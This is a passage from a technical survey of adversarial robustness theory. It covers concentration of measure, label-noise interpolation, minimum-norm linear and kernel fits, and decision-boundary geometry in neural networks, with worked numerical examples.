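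The error region must be larger than a few tiny bumps for the inequality to guarantee noticeable risk at small radii. The smooth model described earlier errs within 0.3 of each wrong label, so its error region has positive probability. But even 50,000 such bumps cover less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the sphere, which is too little for that guarantee.

The calculation also depends on all inputs having the same true label. Suppose instead that the true label is 1 on a 1% cap and 0 elsewhere, and the model always predicts 0. Its ordinary error is 1%, and so is its adversarial risk as defined here, because when an input with label 0 is moved into the cap, the prediction still matches the original input's label. Most papers on concentration compare the prediction with the true label of the *altered* input, and by that definition half of the inputs are vulnerable at ρ = 0.083. The inequality is therefore safest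 when applied to each class separately.

### The nearest-neighbour rule with 1% label noise

The nearest-neighbour rule shows how label noise can create an error region of this size. Neither Paleka and Sanyal nor the papers on concentration discussed below apply the inequality to label noise, so the following calculation is new and unpublished.

The two unit spheres from earlier have centres 4 apart and one class on each. Suppose we draw 50,000 training samples and flip each label with probability η = 1%. An input's nearest training point is typically about 1.31 away, while the other sphere is at least 2 away, so the nearest training point is on the input's own sphere. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong exactly when that point is mislabelled. This happens with probability η for every input, so the expected test error is 1%, however large the training set.

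The error on a particular training set varies slightly around this value. About 250 mislabelled points on each sphere contribute to the error, which a rough calculation puts within about a tenth of a percentage point of 1%. The isoperimetric inequality then gives an adversarial risk of at least about 50% at ρ = 0.083 and at least about 99% at ρ = 0.17. On the same data, the isolated-point interpolator's risk at ρ = 0.083 is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁰.

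The nearest-neighbour rule is even easier to attack, because its errors lie in hundreds of scattered pieces instead of one cap. For a typical input, the nearest mislabelled point is about 1.34 away, only slightly farther than the nearest training point of any kind. Moving the input about 0.045 straight towards the mislabelled point, about 3% of the way, makes that point the nearest. Half of the inputs are therefore vulnerable at about ρ = 0.045.

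With 1,000 training points, the nearest-neighbour rule's error on each sphere is typically between about 0.5% and 1.5%, and even an error of 0.5% guarantees an adversarial risk of 40% at ρ = 0.083. The guarantee for every interpolating model needed more than 10⁷⁰⁷ samples on a single sphere, even at the larger radius of 1/4. The nearest-neighbour rule becomes vulnerable with far fewer samples because it extends each wrong label halfway to the neighbouring training points.

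### What the published theorems prove

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used the isoperimetric inequality to explain errors in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million samples to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3 and no label noise. The network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but PGD confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random inputs. This is consistent with the theory, which implies that even with an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.23.

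The paper's Theorem 5.1 bounds the average distance from a random input to the nearest error by a constant times Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√d. The proof sketch multiplies distances by √2, which would turn a distance of 0.083 into 0.12. Near the equator the factor should be 1, and the paper's simulations of caps match the formula without the √2.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, using from 1,000 samples to an unlimited supply. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest value the theorem allows. Arranging the same amount of error in a cap would therefore have made these networks only slightly less vulnerable. The only remedy on this task is to make fewer errors. A simpler network that squares its hidden values learned the task perfectly from unlimited data. When trained on a million samples, it made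 no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the 500 coefficients that set its decision boundary were wrong, so it would still misclassify some other points.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument beyond spheres. A space is concentrated if most points lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. In such a space, any classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, has adversarial risk close to 1.

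The proof enlarges the error region twice. Suppose that enlarging any set with half of the probability by ρ covers more than 99% of the space. If more than half of the inputs were farther than ρ from a 1% error region, enlarging that set by ρ would reach the error region, a contradiction. So at least half of the inputs lie within ρ of an error, and after a second enlargement, more than 99% lie within 2ρ. On the sphere, these enlargements are the two steps of 0.083.

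This argument covers many distributions for which nobody knows which shape grows least. If pixels varied independently, for example, an attacker could cause an error by changing on the order of √d pixels, which is 28 for an MNIST-sized image if the constant is 1. But pixels in real images are strongly correlated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images form a concentrated space.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a lower bound on adversarial risk that doesn't require any ordinary error. With two or more classes, the classifier assigns at least one class no more than half of the sphere. The other labels fill the rest, and expanding that region by a small radius covers nearly the whole sphere. If two classes each fill half of the sphere in 784 dimensions, at least 97% of one class is misclassified or vulnerable at ρ = 0.1.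 The bound weakens as a class becomes more concentrated, and at this radius it vanishes if the class occupies less than about 1/80 of the sphere.

Shafahi and colleagues call tightly packed data "concentrated", which is confusing because such data can escape the effects of concentration of measure. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses the word in the same way and proves, as a converse, that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must put most of its probability into a small volume.

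How much a small error region raises adversarial risk also depends on the norm. For images uniform on the 784-dimensional pixel cube, a theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that at least half of the images lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.93 of a 1% error region. Two random images are typically about 11.4 apart. In the maximum norm, which the label-noise experiments used, the effect largely disappears. For example, a model that errs only where the first pixel is below 0.01 has an ordinary error of 1%, and at ρ = 0.2 its adversarial risk is 21%, however many other pixels there are.

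Adding pixels does not by itself make images harder to classify robustly. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height, which doubles the Euclidean length of every image, also doubles the perturbation needed to defeat the best possible classifier. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the enlarged images, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in training.

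### Are real images concentrated?

The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* divides research on concentration into proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable and attempts to measure concentration in real data. The measurements are much more encouraging than the proofs.

Measuring concentration means finding the region that holds at least a share α of the images and grows least when enlarged by ρ. A classifier that errs only in this region has the lowest adversarial risk possible at that error rate. Nobody can search every region, but any region found gives an upper limit, apart from sampling error, on the adversarial risk that concentration makes unavoidable.

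Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such regions in the maximum norm. They grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then measured the region and its enlargement on test images. With an error rate close to that of an adversarially trained network, they found:

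| Data and attack radius | Adversarial risk of the region found | Measured adversarial error of the network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.21% | 52.96% |

Concentration could therefore account for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it might have accounted for most of the measured error, but only if no better region existed.

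*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found much better regions by searching half-spaces. A half-space contains every image whose weighted sum of pixels falls on one side of a threshold. For example, the darkest 5% of photographs form a half-space. An attacker who can darken each pixel by at most 8/255 can push an image into that half-space only if the image is already nearly as dark.

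They first tested their method on artificial Gaussian data, where theory gives the answer. For a region that holds half of the data, the true minimum after enlargement was 84.13%, and their method found 84.18%. The 2019 method could not find any region that failed to grow to cover all the data. On images, the risks after enlargement were:

| Data | Minimum error | Attack radius | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
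|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

An ordinary error of about 5% on CIFAR-10 thus forces only about one extra percentage point of adversarial risk at 8/255. Concentration can't explain most of DenseNet121's 80% adversarial error with 10% label noise, which occurred at ρ = 0.004, about 1/255. Even at twice that radius, the half-space grew by only about 0.14 points. The network's ordinary error may have been well above 5%, but if the images are roughly normally distributed along the direction that defines the half-space, a region containing 20% of them would still grow by less than half a point.

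These regions are unlike the mistakes of ordinary networks, none of which misclassifies all dark photographs and gets everything else right. Prescott and colleagues do not claim that any training method could produce such a classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors of leading models tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain. Limiting the search to such images can only raise the smallest adversarial risk it finds, so concentration may matter somewhat more for realistic errors than the half-spaces suggest.

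Human performance gives another reason to doubt that concentration makes image classifiers vulnerable. The theorems apply to any fixed classification rule with a constant error rate, including a person's. People mislabelled about 9% of CIFAR-10 images in the relabelling mentioned earlier. If the images were highly concentrated at a radius of 8/255, nearly every image would be within that distance of one that people misjudge. Yet people usually see no change of class when a network's attacker alters an image this slightly. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the attacker chose those changes to fool a network. PGD cannot calculate how a person's answer depends on each pixel, so an equally strong test of human vision would be much harder to run.

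Gilmer and colleagues used two half-spaces to show how much the direction of errors can matter on MNIST. The first lies along the direction in which the images vary most. It contains 1% of the images, and the average Euclidean distance from an image to it is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so its errors could have been farther away at the same error rate. The second lies along a direction in which the images hardly vary. It contains only 0.01% of the images, but the average distance to it is 0.084. A network whose errors lie in such directions can be almost perfectly accurate and still have an error very close to nearly every image.

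## How many samples suffice when the model is the smallest-norm linear or kernel fit?

The guarantee for every interpolating model needs exponentially many samples because it must cover the isolated-point interpolator. A theorem about a single training rule avoids this requirement because it can also use how that rule behaves between the training points. For the smallest-norm linear fit, fewer samples than dimensions can be enough for high adversarial risk.

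### The minimum-norm fit and its attacker

Suppose each training response is a linear function of the input plus noise, y = ⟨θ, x⟩ + ξ, where θ contains the d true weights and ξ has variance σ². If d exceeds the number of training samples m, infinitely many weight vectors w reproduce all m responses. The minimum-norm fit is the one with the smallest Euclidean length ‖w‖. Gradient descent on the squared error finds this fit when started from zero, so ordinary linear regression has an inductive bias toward it.

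Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, compare two risks of this fit. The standard risk is the average squared difference between ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨θ, x⟩ on a new input. For the adversarial risk, an attacker first moves x by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ. The best move is straight along w or straight against it, which changes the prediction by ρ‖w‖. An ordinary error of e therefore becomes |e| + ρ‖w‖, and squaring and averaging gives

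standard risk + ρ²‖w‖² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 · (standard risk + ρ²‖w‖²).

A linear model with a small standard risk is thus vulnerable only if its weight vector is long. Hao and Zhang prove in Theorem 1 that, under conditions that make overfitting benign and with enough noise, the standard risk tends to zero as m grows, while the adversarial risk divided by ρ² tends to infinity. The true function's adversarial risk is only ρ²‖θ‖², so the fitted model is far more vulnerable than the true function.

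### How fitting noise lengthens the weight vector

The theorem's conditions concern the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along its d perpendicular principal directions. Overfitting is benign when a few large eigenvalues precede a long tail of small ones. Two effective ranks measure the length of the tail after the first k eigenvalues:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

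R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

If the tail consists of q equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal q. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, r_k is about 2 and R_k is about 3 however many eigenvalues there are, because the first few make up most of their sum.

Let k\* be the first k at which r_k reaches a fixed multiple of m, let S be the sum of the eigenvalues after k\*, and let R be the value of R_k at k\*. Overfitting is benign if k\*/m and m/R both tend to zero and the true weights satisfy two further conditions that keep the fit from losing much of the signal.

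With so many tail directions, the tail parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about S. To fit a noise value ξ at a training input, the minimum-norm rule adds ξ/S times that input's tail part to w. This changes the prediction by ξ at that input and hardly at all elsewhere. The addition has squared length ξ²/S, and the m additions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add up:

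added squared norm ≈ σ²m/S.

A new input's tail part is nearly perpendicular to all of these additions, so they contribute only about σ²m/R to the standard risk. Error in estimating the weights in the leading directions contributes about σ²k\*/m more. But the attacker can move the input along the additions and change the prediction by ρ times their combined length.

Hao and Zhang require the noise variance σ² to be much larger than S/m, meaning that σ²m/S tends to infinity. If σ² stays constant, this normally follows from the other conditions, because the fit keeps the signal only if S/m tends to zero.

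### A million small eigenvalues

Suppose one eigenvalue is 1, a million others are 10⁻⁵, and the true function returns the first coordinate. Let m = 10,000, σ² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. Then r₀ = 11 and r₁ = 10⁶, so k\* = 1, S = 10 and R = 10⁶.

The true signal contributes only about 1 to the squared norm, while fitting the noise adds 0.1 × 10,000/10 = 100. The standard risk is about 0.1 × (1/10,000 + 10,000/1,000,000), or 0.001. The attacker adds at least 0.1² × 101, bringing the adversarial risk to about 1. This is as bad as always predicting zero, since the true function has variance 1. The true function's adversarial risk is 0.01.

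The attack moves a typical input by 0.1, only 3% of its length of 3.3. But the movement is almost entirely in the tail, where the data have a standard deviation of about 0.003 in each direction. Researchers call directions along which the data hardly vary off-manifold. With a tail weight vector of length 10, the ordinary variation in the tail shifts predictions by about 0.03, whereas the attack shifts them by 1.

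This does not depend on the covering argument. Any two inputs are at least about 4.4 apart, so perturbing a test input cannot reach a training point, and the general guarantee would require more than 10 to the power of a million samples. An isolated-point interpolator would fit the same noise and have an adversarial risk of about 0.01.

For Gaussian inputs, the risks change with the training-set size as follows:

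| Training samples m | Added squared norm | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 0.001 | 1.07 |
| 100,000 | 1,110 | 0.011 | 11.7 |

More data make the smallest-norm fit steadily easier to attack. The curse of sample size described earlier requires attack balls that contain many training points, but here the balls contain none, and the damage comes from the smallest-norm rule. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* bounds the best risk over all interpolating estimators and notes that results about one fit do not rule out more robust interpolating ones.

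### Does a ridge penalty remove the problem?

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared training error plus τ‖w‖², so it can leave part of the noise unfitted. A penalty τ reduces the added squared norm from σ²m/S to about σ²mS/(S + mτ)². In the example with 10,000 samples, τ = 0.01 reduces the added squared norm from about 100 to 0.8. The standard risk falls to about 0.00014 and the adversarial risk to about 0.02.

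Hao and Zhang's Theorem 2 describes problems with no such easy remedy. In these problems, the eigenvalues and the true weights decay slowly, so the small-variance directions also carry signal, and the noise is not large enough to overwhelm that signal. A penalty strong enough to suppress the noise then also suppresses useful weights. For every τ, either the adversarial risk divided by ρ² tends to infinity, or the ratio of the standard risk to that of the interpolating fit does (relative to ‖θ‖²).

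The theorem compares rates, so it is weaker than a claim that the two risks cannot both be small. The interpolating fit's standard risk tends to zero. A ridge fit's standard risk may also tend to zero, but more slowly, while its adversarial risk stays bounded. Hao and Zhang note that if the eigenvalues or true weights decay rapidly, keeping only the leading directions gives a fit that is both accurate and robust. In practice, one may not know how many directions to keep.

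### Very wide networks

A linear fit on raw pixels cannot interpolate 50,000 noisy images, because it has only 784 weights for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Hao and Zhang therefore extend their result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. If a network has enough hidden units, its weights barely change from their random starting values during training, so its output is almost linear in those changes. Gradient descent then finds the smallest change that fits the data.

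Their Theorem 3 shows that the adversarial risk is at least of order

ρ²σ² · mS/L²,

where L is the sum of all the eigenvalues of the input covariance. If the tail holds most of the variance, L is close to S and the formula agrees with the linear one. When the leading directions hold most of it, the bound is smaller. The reason is that the network's nonlinearity adds a term proportional to L to the equations for the fit, which acts like a built-in ridge penalty. Under the theorem's conditions the bound still tends to infinity, while the standard risk tends to zero.

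These conditions exclude the image experiments, because they require the number of input dimensions to grow faster than the number of samples, and the number of hidden units to grow faster than the square of the dimension. In Hao and Zhang's example, the dimension is the square of the number of samples (d = m²), which is about the same growth that Frei and colleagues' theorem on benign overfitting requires. The extension shows that the mechanism can operate in a nonlinear model, but it does not cover networks whose weights move far from their starting values.

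### From squared error to wrong labels

For a classifier, the attack radius at which adversarial risk becomes large shrinks, but the risk itself cannot tend to infinity because it is a probability. Hao and Zhang prove no theorem about classification, but a direct calculation shows that their mechanism also applies in a simple classification case.

With the same million tail directions, the first coordinate is now +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The training labels are also +1 and −1, with a fraction η flipped at random. On average, a label equals 1 − 2η times the first coordinate, and the flips act as noise of variance 4η(1 − η). The minimum-norm fit w to these labels has a weight of about 1 − 2η on the first coordinate and a tail of squared length 4η(1 − η)m/S. It predicts the class from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩.

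With m = 10,000 and η = 10%, the tail has a length of about 19. Scores on new inputs are about 0.8 or −0.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the test error is practically zero even though the model reproduces about 1,000 wrong labels. Yet an attacker can change the predicted class of a typical input by moving it 0.8/19, or 0.042, when the class centres are 2 apart. For other noise rates, the radius that exposes half of the inputs is:

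| Share of wrong labels | Radius that exposes half of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.042 |

For small ρ, half of the inputs are vulnerable once

m ≈ (1 − 2η)²S / (4η(1 − η)ρ²).

At ρ = 0.05 and η = 10%, this is about 7,100 samples. The dimension matters only through S, the total variance in the tail, provided the tail has many more directions than there are samples.

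The calculation uses a squared-error fit, but classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss. Gradient descent on that loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training point. The two rules are nearly the same here because almost every training point is the same distance from the boundary.

The ordinary error stays small in this example because there are many more dimensions than samples. Wen and colleagues studied the maximum-margin classifier on two Gaussian clusters when d is a fixed multiple of m. With correct labels, its ordinary test error tends to zero as m grows, but if a constant share of the labels is flipped, that error stays above a positive constant. As on the sphere, if the classifier errs on even 1% of a cluster, at least half of the cluster's inputs lie within 2.3 standard deviations of an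 error.

### Can interpolation hurt without noise?

Hao and Zhang say that a minimum-norm fit is always robust when there is no noise (σ² = 0). The fitted w is then the projection of the true θ onto the span of the training inputs. A projection cannot be longer than the original vector, so the model is no steeper than the true function.

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and d/m tends to a constant. The attacker can only change an input in ways that leave the true response unchanged, so the true function has zero adversarial risk. They derive an exact limiting formula for the adversarial risk and find that a positive ridge penalty lowers this risk, even when the responses are noiseless.

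The penalty helps because the model's error has two parts. The fit gives the true direction too little weight, and it puts some weight on directions that do not matter. Only the second part helps the attacker. A larger penalty increases the first part but at first reduces the second part faster. Without an attack, both parts count equally and the best penalty is zero.

Their formula implies a modest effect. With a true weight vector of length 1, ρ = 0.4 and d twice m, the interpolating fit has an adversarial risk of 0.77, compared with about 0.75 for the best ridge fit. When d is eight times m, the interpolating fit's adversarial risk is 1.09, which is worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero. But the interpolating fit's standard risk is already 0.875 there, so it has learned little of the function.

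The two results are compatible because Hao and Zhang call a fit robust if its adversarial risk stays bounded, whereas Donhauser and colleagues ask whether a different fit would do better. Without noise, interpolation can do worse than another fit, but the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm fit cannot grow without limit as it does in Theorem 1.

Interpolation can hurt in more ways in classification. Donhauser and colleagues trained linear classifiers against attacks bounded in the maximum norm, using 1,000 correctly labelled samples in 8,000 dimensions, where the true label was the sign of the first coordinate. The penalised classifier had lower ordinary and adversarial risk than the one that maximised its margin on attacked training data. An attack of size ρ can shift the classifier's output by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, so many small weights can together make it vulnerable.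 Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that keeping a wide margin on all of many nearly perpendicular training points forces the classifier to use many coordinates, while the penalty favours solutions with fewer.

Flipping a moderate share of the training labels even reduced the adversarial risk of the unpenalised classifier. With enough wrong labels, no linear rule could fit every attacked training point, so training stopped producing the maximum-margin solution. A well-chosen penalty still gave a lower risk than no penalty at every noise level tested. Wrong labels can evidently help when they prevent interpolation, though the harm in Hao and Zhang's theorem comes from fitting them.

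Donhauser and colleagues also trained shallow neural networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in a cleaned version of MNIST. Stopping training early gave higher accuracy under attack than training to convergence. The effect therefore occurs even when few or no labels are wrong, and it may explain part of the vulnerability of networks trained without added noise.

### Adversarial training that overfits benignly

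*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong labels and remain robust. The data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise of roughly unit size in every coordinate. The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order m² log m and m‖μ‖², where m is the number of samples, and the share η of wrong labels to be below a small constant. If ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4), but no faster than √d, the adversarial risk for a fixed Euclidean radius approaches η. This is the best possible value because the paper measures risk against noisy labels.

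Against Euclidean attacks, adversarial training gives the same largest-margin linear rule as ordinary training, because the attack reduces every training point's distance to the boundary by the same ρ. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, the training points lie about 0.052 from the boundary and typical new inputs about 0.042. At ρ = 0.05, the attacker succeeds on about 99% of new inputs but on none of the training points, so adversarial training at that radius would have no training errors to correct.

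Hao and Zhang attribute Chen and colleagues' positive result to low noise, which is right if noise is measured relative to S/m, as in their own condition. In the cluster model, S is about d, which exceeds m², so the ratio σ²m/S is less than 1/m. Wrong labels need not be rare, because the data vary so much in every direction that a tiny weight vector can fit every label.

The size of the attack relative to the data's variation is therefore decisive. Chen and colleagues limit the Euclidean radius to a constant, comparable with the data's standard deviation along any single direction. A classifier that withstands ordinary variation of that size can also withstand the attack. By contrast, in the example with a million small eigenvalues, an attack of 0.05 is about 16 times the tail's standard deviation of 0.003. Attacks measured in norms closer to the maximum norm are harder to defend against,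 and the radius the theorem allows for them shrinks as d grows.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on 50 training samples with 10% label noise, averaging ten runs. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, adversarial risk fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, which is below the theorem's threshold, the risk fell and then rose. The classifiers fitted every training label in all cases. Two-layer networks showed similar trends, but all of these experiments used artificial clusters.

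### Smoothest fits in a fixed number of dimensions

Minimum-norm fits behave differently when d stays fixed and m grows. Here the norm is a Sobolev norm, which measures smoothness by combining the size of a function with the sizes of its derivatives up to some order k, each calculated from an average p-th power. For p = 2, the interpolating function with the smallest norm is the kernel regression fit with a matching kernel. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* proves that if k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, the standard risk of minimum-norm interpolating fits stays above a positive constant, however large the training set. Their adversarial risk therefore cannot vanish either.

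The proof limits how sharply the function can change near a noisy training point:

1. Placing a separate bump on each training point gives one interpolating function, whose norm is an upper limit on the smallest possible norm.
2. A constant share of the training points are noisy and lie at least of order m^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour.
3. The norm's total budget is too small for the function to return quickly to the true value around most of these points. Each one therefore causes errors in a region with a volume of order 1/m.

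The number of such points is proportional to m, so their error regions together occupy a constant share of the input space. The nearest-neighbour rule spreads its wrong labels over regions of similar size.

The result also covers fits whose norm is within a factor γ of the minimum, but the guaranteed error falls as γ grows. For d = 3, p = 2 and k = 2, it scales as 1/γ⁶, so doubling γ divides it by 64. A function with very narrow spikes at the noisy points can have an error below the bound for near-minimum-norm fits because its norm is far larger. The paper cites Haas and colleagues (2023), who show that kernel regression can fit noise benignly in a fixed dimension with a suitable kernel.

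The theorem applies to losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the response. Whether it extends to classification losses is open. Its constant depends on d in an unspecified way, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the risk for 50,000 images in 784 dimensions.

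## Which tendencies of trained neural networks make them vulnerable with few samples?

When a neural network fits a wrong label, the region it misclassifies can be narrow where the data lie and wide just beside them. Ordinary inputs never land in the wide part, so test error stays low, but an attacker can reach it with a small perturbation. Several theorems also show that gradient training can make two-layer networks easy to attack even when every label is correct. Both effects occur with modest training sets, but only the first makes adversarial risk depend on the noise rate η.

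### Wide error regions just off the data

Theorem 7 of Paleka and Sanyal gives a simple example of the first mechanism. The inputs lie on a line segment of length W in the plane. The true label is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half. A gap around the midpoint stops the attacker from moving an input along the line into the other class.

The theorem compares two classes of models that fit noisy labels on these data. The first class contains the isolated-point interpolator. Each wrong label makes this interpolator vulnerable on an interval of length at most 2ρ, and there are ηm wrong labels on average, so its expected adversarial risk is at most 2ρηm/W.

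Models in the second class place a T-shaped region above each training point that has the wrong label 1. The stem is a vertical line of zero width that rises from the training point. The flat top lies less than ρ above the data and extends a distance γ to each side. The model answers 1 throughout the T. A random input almost never falls on a stem, so the test error is zero, but the attacker can push any input under the top straight up into it. (The printed definition differs slightly: it puts the tops on the data line itself and answers 0 outside the Ts, even where the true label is 1. The paper's drawing and proof match the version given here.)

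To find the risk, take an input in the left half, away from the ends. A given training sample lands within γ of it and receives a wrong label with probability 2γη/W. All m samples fail to do so with probability (1 − 2γη/W)ᵐ, so the expected adversarial risk is about

½ · (1 − exp(−2γηm/W)).

The paper's lower bound is the smaller of 2γηm/W and 1/2. It has the right order but is up to about 2.5 times too high for this version, because it ignores overlaps between the tops and counts wrong labels in both halves.

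T-shaped regions create more adversarial risk than isolated points only if their tops are wide. For example, with W = 1, ρ = 0.001, η = 10% and m = 100, about ten labels are wrong, and the isolated-point interpolator's expected risk is at most 2%. T-shaped regions with γ = 0.002 also expose about 2% of inputs, but with γ = 0.05 they expose about 32%.

Theorem 7 sets m to a constant multiple of 1/η, which keeps the expected number of wrong labels constant. The risk then stays above a constant only if γ is comparable to W. The class allows any γ above ρ, so the theorem needs a further restriction to wide tops. Paleka and Sanyal chose the class to make their point and call it an illustration of what might happen in neural networks, not an exact explanation.

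Wide tops reduce the number of samples needed because each wrong label exposes more inputs. On a k-dimensional data surface, tops of radius γ would expose about (γ/ρ)ᵏ times as much volume to an attack of radius ρ as isolated points do. On CIFAR-10, most test images have no training image within 0.220 in the maximum norm, yet attacks of 0.004 succeeded on 80% of them at η = 0.1. Tops would have to extend at least 55 times as far as the attack to explain this. On a 13-dimensional surface, that would reduce the required number of samples by a factor of more than 10²². Wide tops might also explain why the measured error depends so little on the attack radius, because once an attacker can reach the tops, a larger radius exposes few additional inputs.

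Networks may form wide tops because no training points lie off the data surface to force a quick return to the correct answer there. Paleka and Sanyal cite a 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues as evidence that networks behave more smoothly off the data surface than on it.

### Fifty training points in three dimensions

Paleka and Sanyal looked for the same shape in a trained network. They drew 50 points with coordinates X, Y and Z. X was uniform on [0, 1], Y was normal with a moderate spread, and Z was normal with a very small one. The true label was 1 when X exceeded 0.5. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted all 50 labels, including the flipped ones.

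They then plotted the network's predictions on three flat slices, at Z = −0.04, 0 and 0.04, with an attack radius of ρ = 0.04. The network gave nearly every point on one outer slice the same prediction, and nearly every point on the other the opposite prediction. An attacker can therefore change almost any prediction by moving an input up or down along Z. An attacker who stays within the middle slice must move the input close to a mislabelled point, and the five discs of radius 0.04 around those points contain at most about 10% of inputs.

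Paleka and Sanyal report an adversarial risk of 100%, which they read off plots from three runs rather than measuring it by attacking test inputs. They also plotted networks trained on the correct labels, but they give no measured adversarial error for these networks or for the ones trained with wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the risk the wrong labels cause.

The meaning of the result also depends on whether the spread of Z, which the paper gives as 0.001, is a standard deviation or a variance. The paper does not say. If it is a standard deviation, the attack moves inputs 40 standard deviations away from the data. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and about a fifth of ordinary inputs lie beyond the outer slices. The network would then misclassify roughly 10% of inputs without any attack, and the attack would not be off-manifold.

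The network's random starting weights are unlikely to be responsible. With the default settings of PyTorch, a common software library, such a network's output would initially change by only about 0.005 over a distance of 0.04. Training must have made the network much steeper along Z, possibly because small differences in Z helped it separate the mislabelled points from their neighbours.

### Does the decision boundary follow the data?

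*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed a more general account of off-manifold attacks. In this account, the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to the other, starts in a random position. Training first moves it, usually quickly, very close to the low-dimensional surface that contains the images. The boundary then more slowly develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training example on the side that matches its label.

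On this account, the boundary is a short distance from nearly every image, in a direction perpendicular to the image surface. An attack in that direction adds a pattern unlike the variation between real images, which would explain why the changes look like random noise instead of features of the other class. Paleka and Sanyal point out that a wide dimple around a mislabelled example would resemble a T-shaped region.

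Shamir and colleagues report supporting experiments on artificial data and natural images. Tanay and Griffin (2016) had earlier argued, similarly, that the boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data along directions of low variance. The MNIST half-space described earlier shows that this is geometrically possible, because it contains almost no images but lies close to nearly all of them.

However, off-manifold attacks cannot be the whole explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites Stutz and colleagues (2019), who also found adversarial examples on the data surface. In the experiment on concentric spheres, PGD likewise found errors when confined to the inner sphere.

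### Simplicity bias

Networks may also be vulnerable because of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple rules rather than robust ones. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments by Shah and colleagues (2020) as evidence that this bias harms robustness. Suppose one coordinate separates two classes at a single threshold, with a gap of 0.1 between them. A second coordinate separates them by a gap of 2, but the classes alternate along it in several stripes. A network that uses only the first coordinate can be perfectly accurate, yet an attacker can change its output for points at the edge of the gap by moving them slightly more than 0.05. A network that used the second coordinate could withstand shifts of almost 1 along it.

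Paleka and Sanyal also cite a 2022 study by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that links simplicity bias to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during some fast forms of adversarial training.

Simplicity bias can make a network vulnerable without any label noise, but it does not by itself explain why fitting wrong labels makes the network more vulnerable. A strong preference for simple rules would leave random wrong labels unfitted, as happened early in training in the two-digit experiment. To explain the added vulnerability, the bias would have to affect *how* the network eventually fits those labels, for instance by favouring a few broad error regions over many narrow ones.

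### Training that keeps weights small

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that gradient training can produce a fragile two-layer ReLU network even when a robust one would fit the same labels. Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score s(x) is a weighted sum of these outputs, and the sign of s(x) gives the predicted class, +1 or −1.

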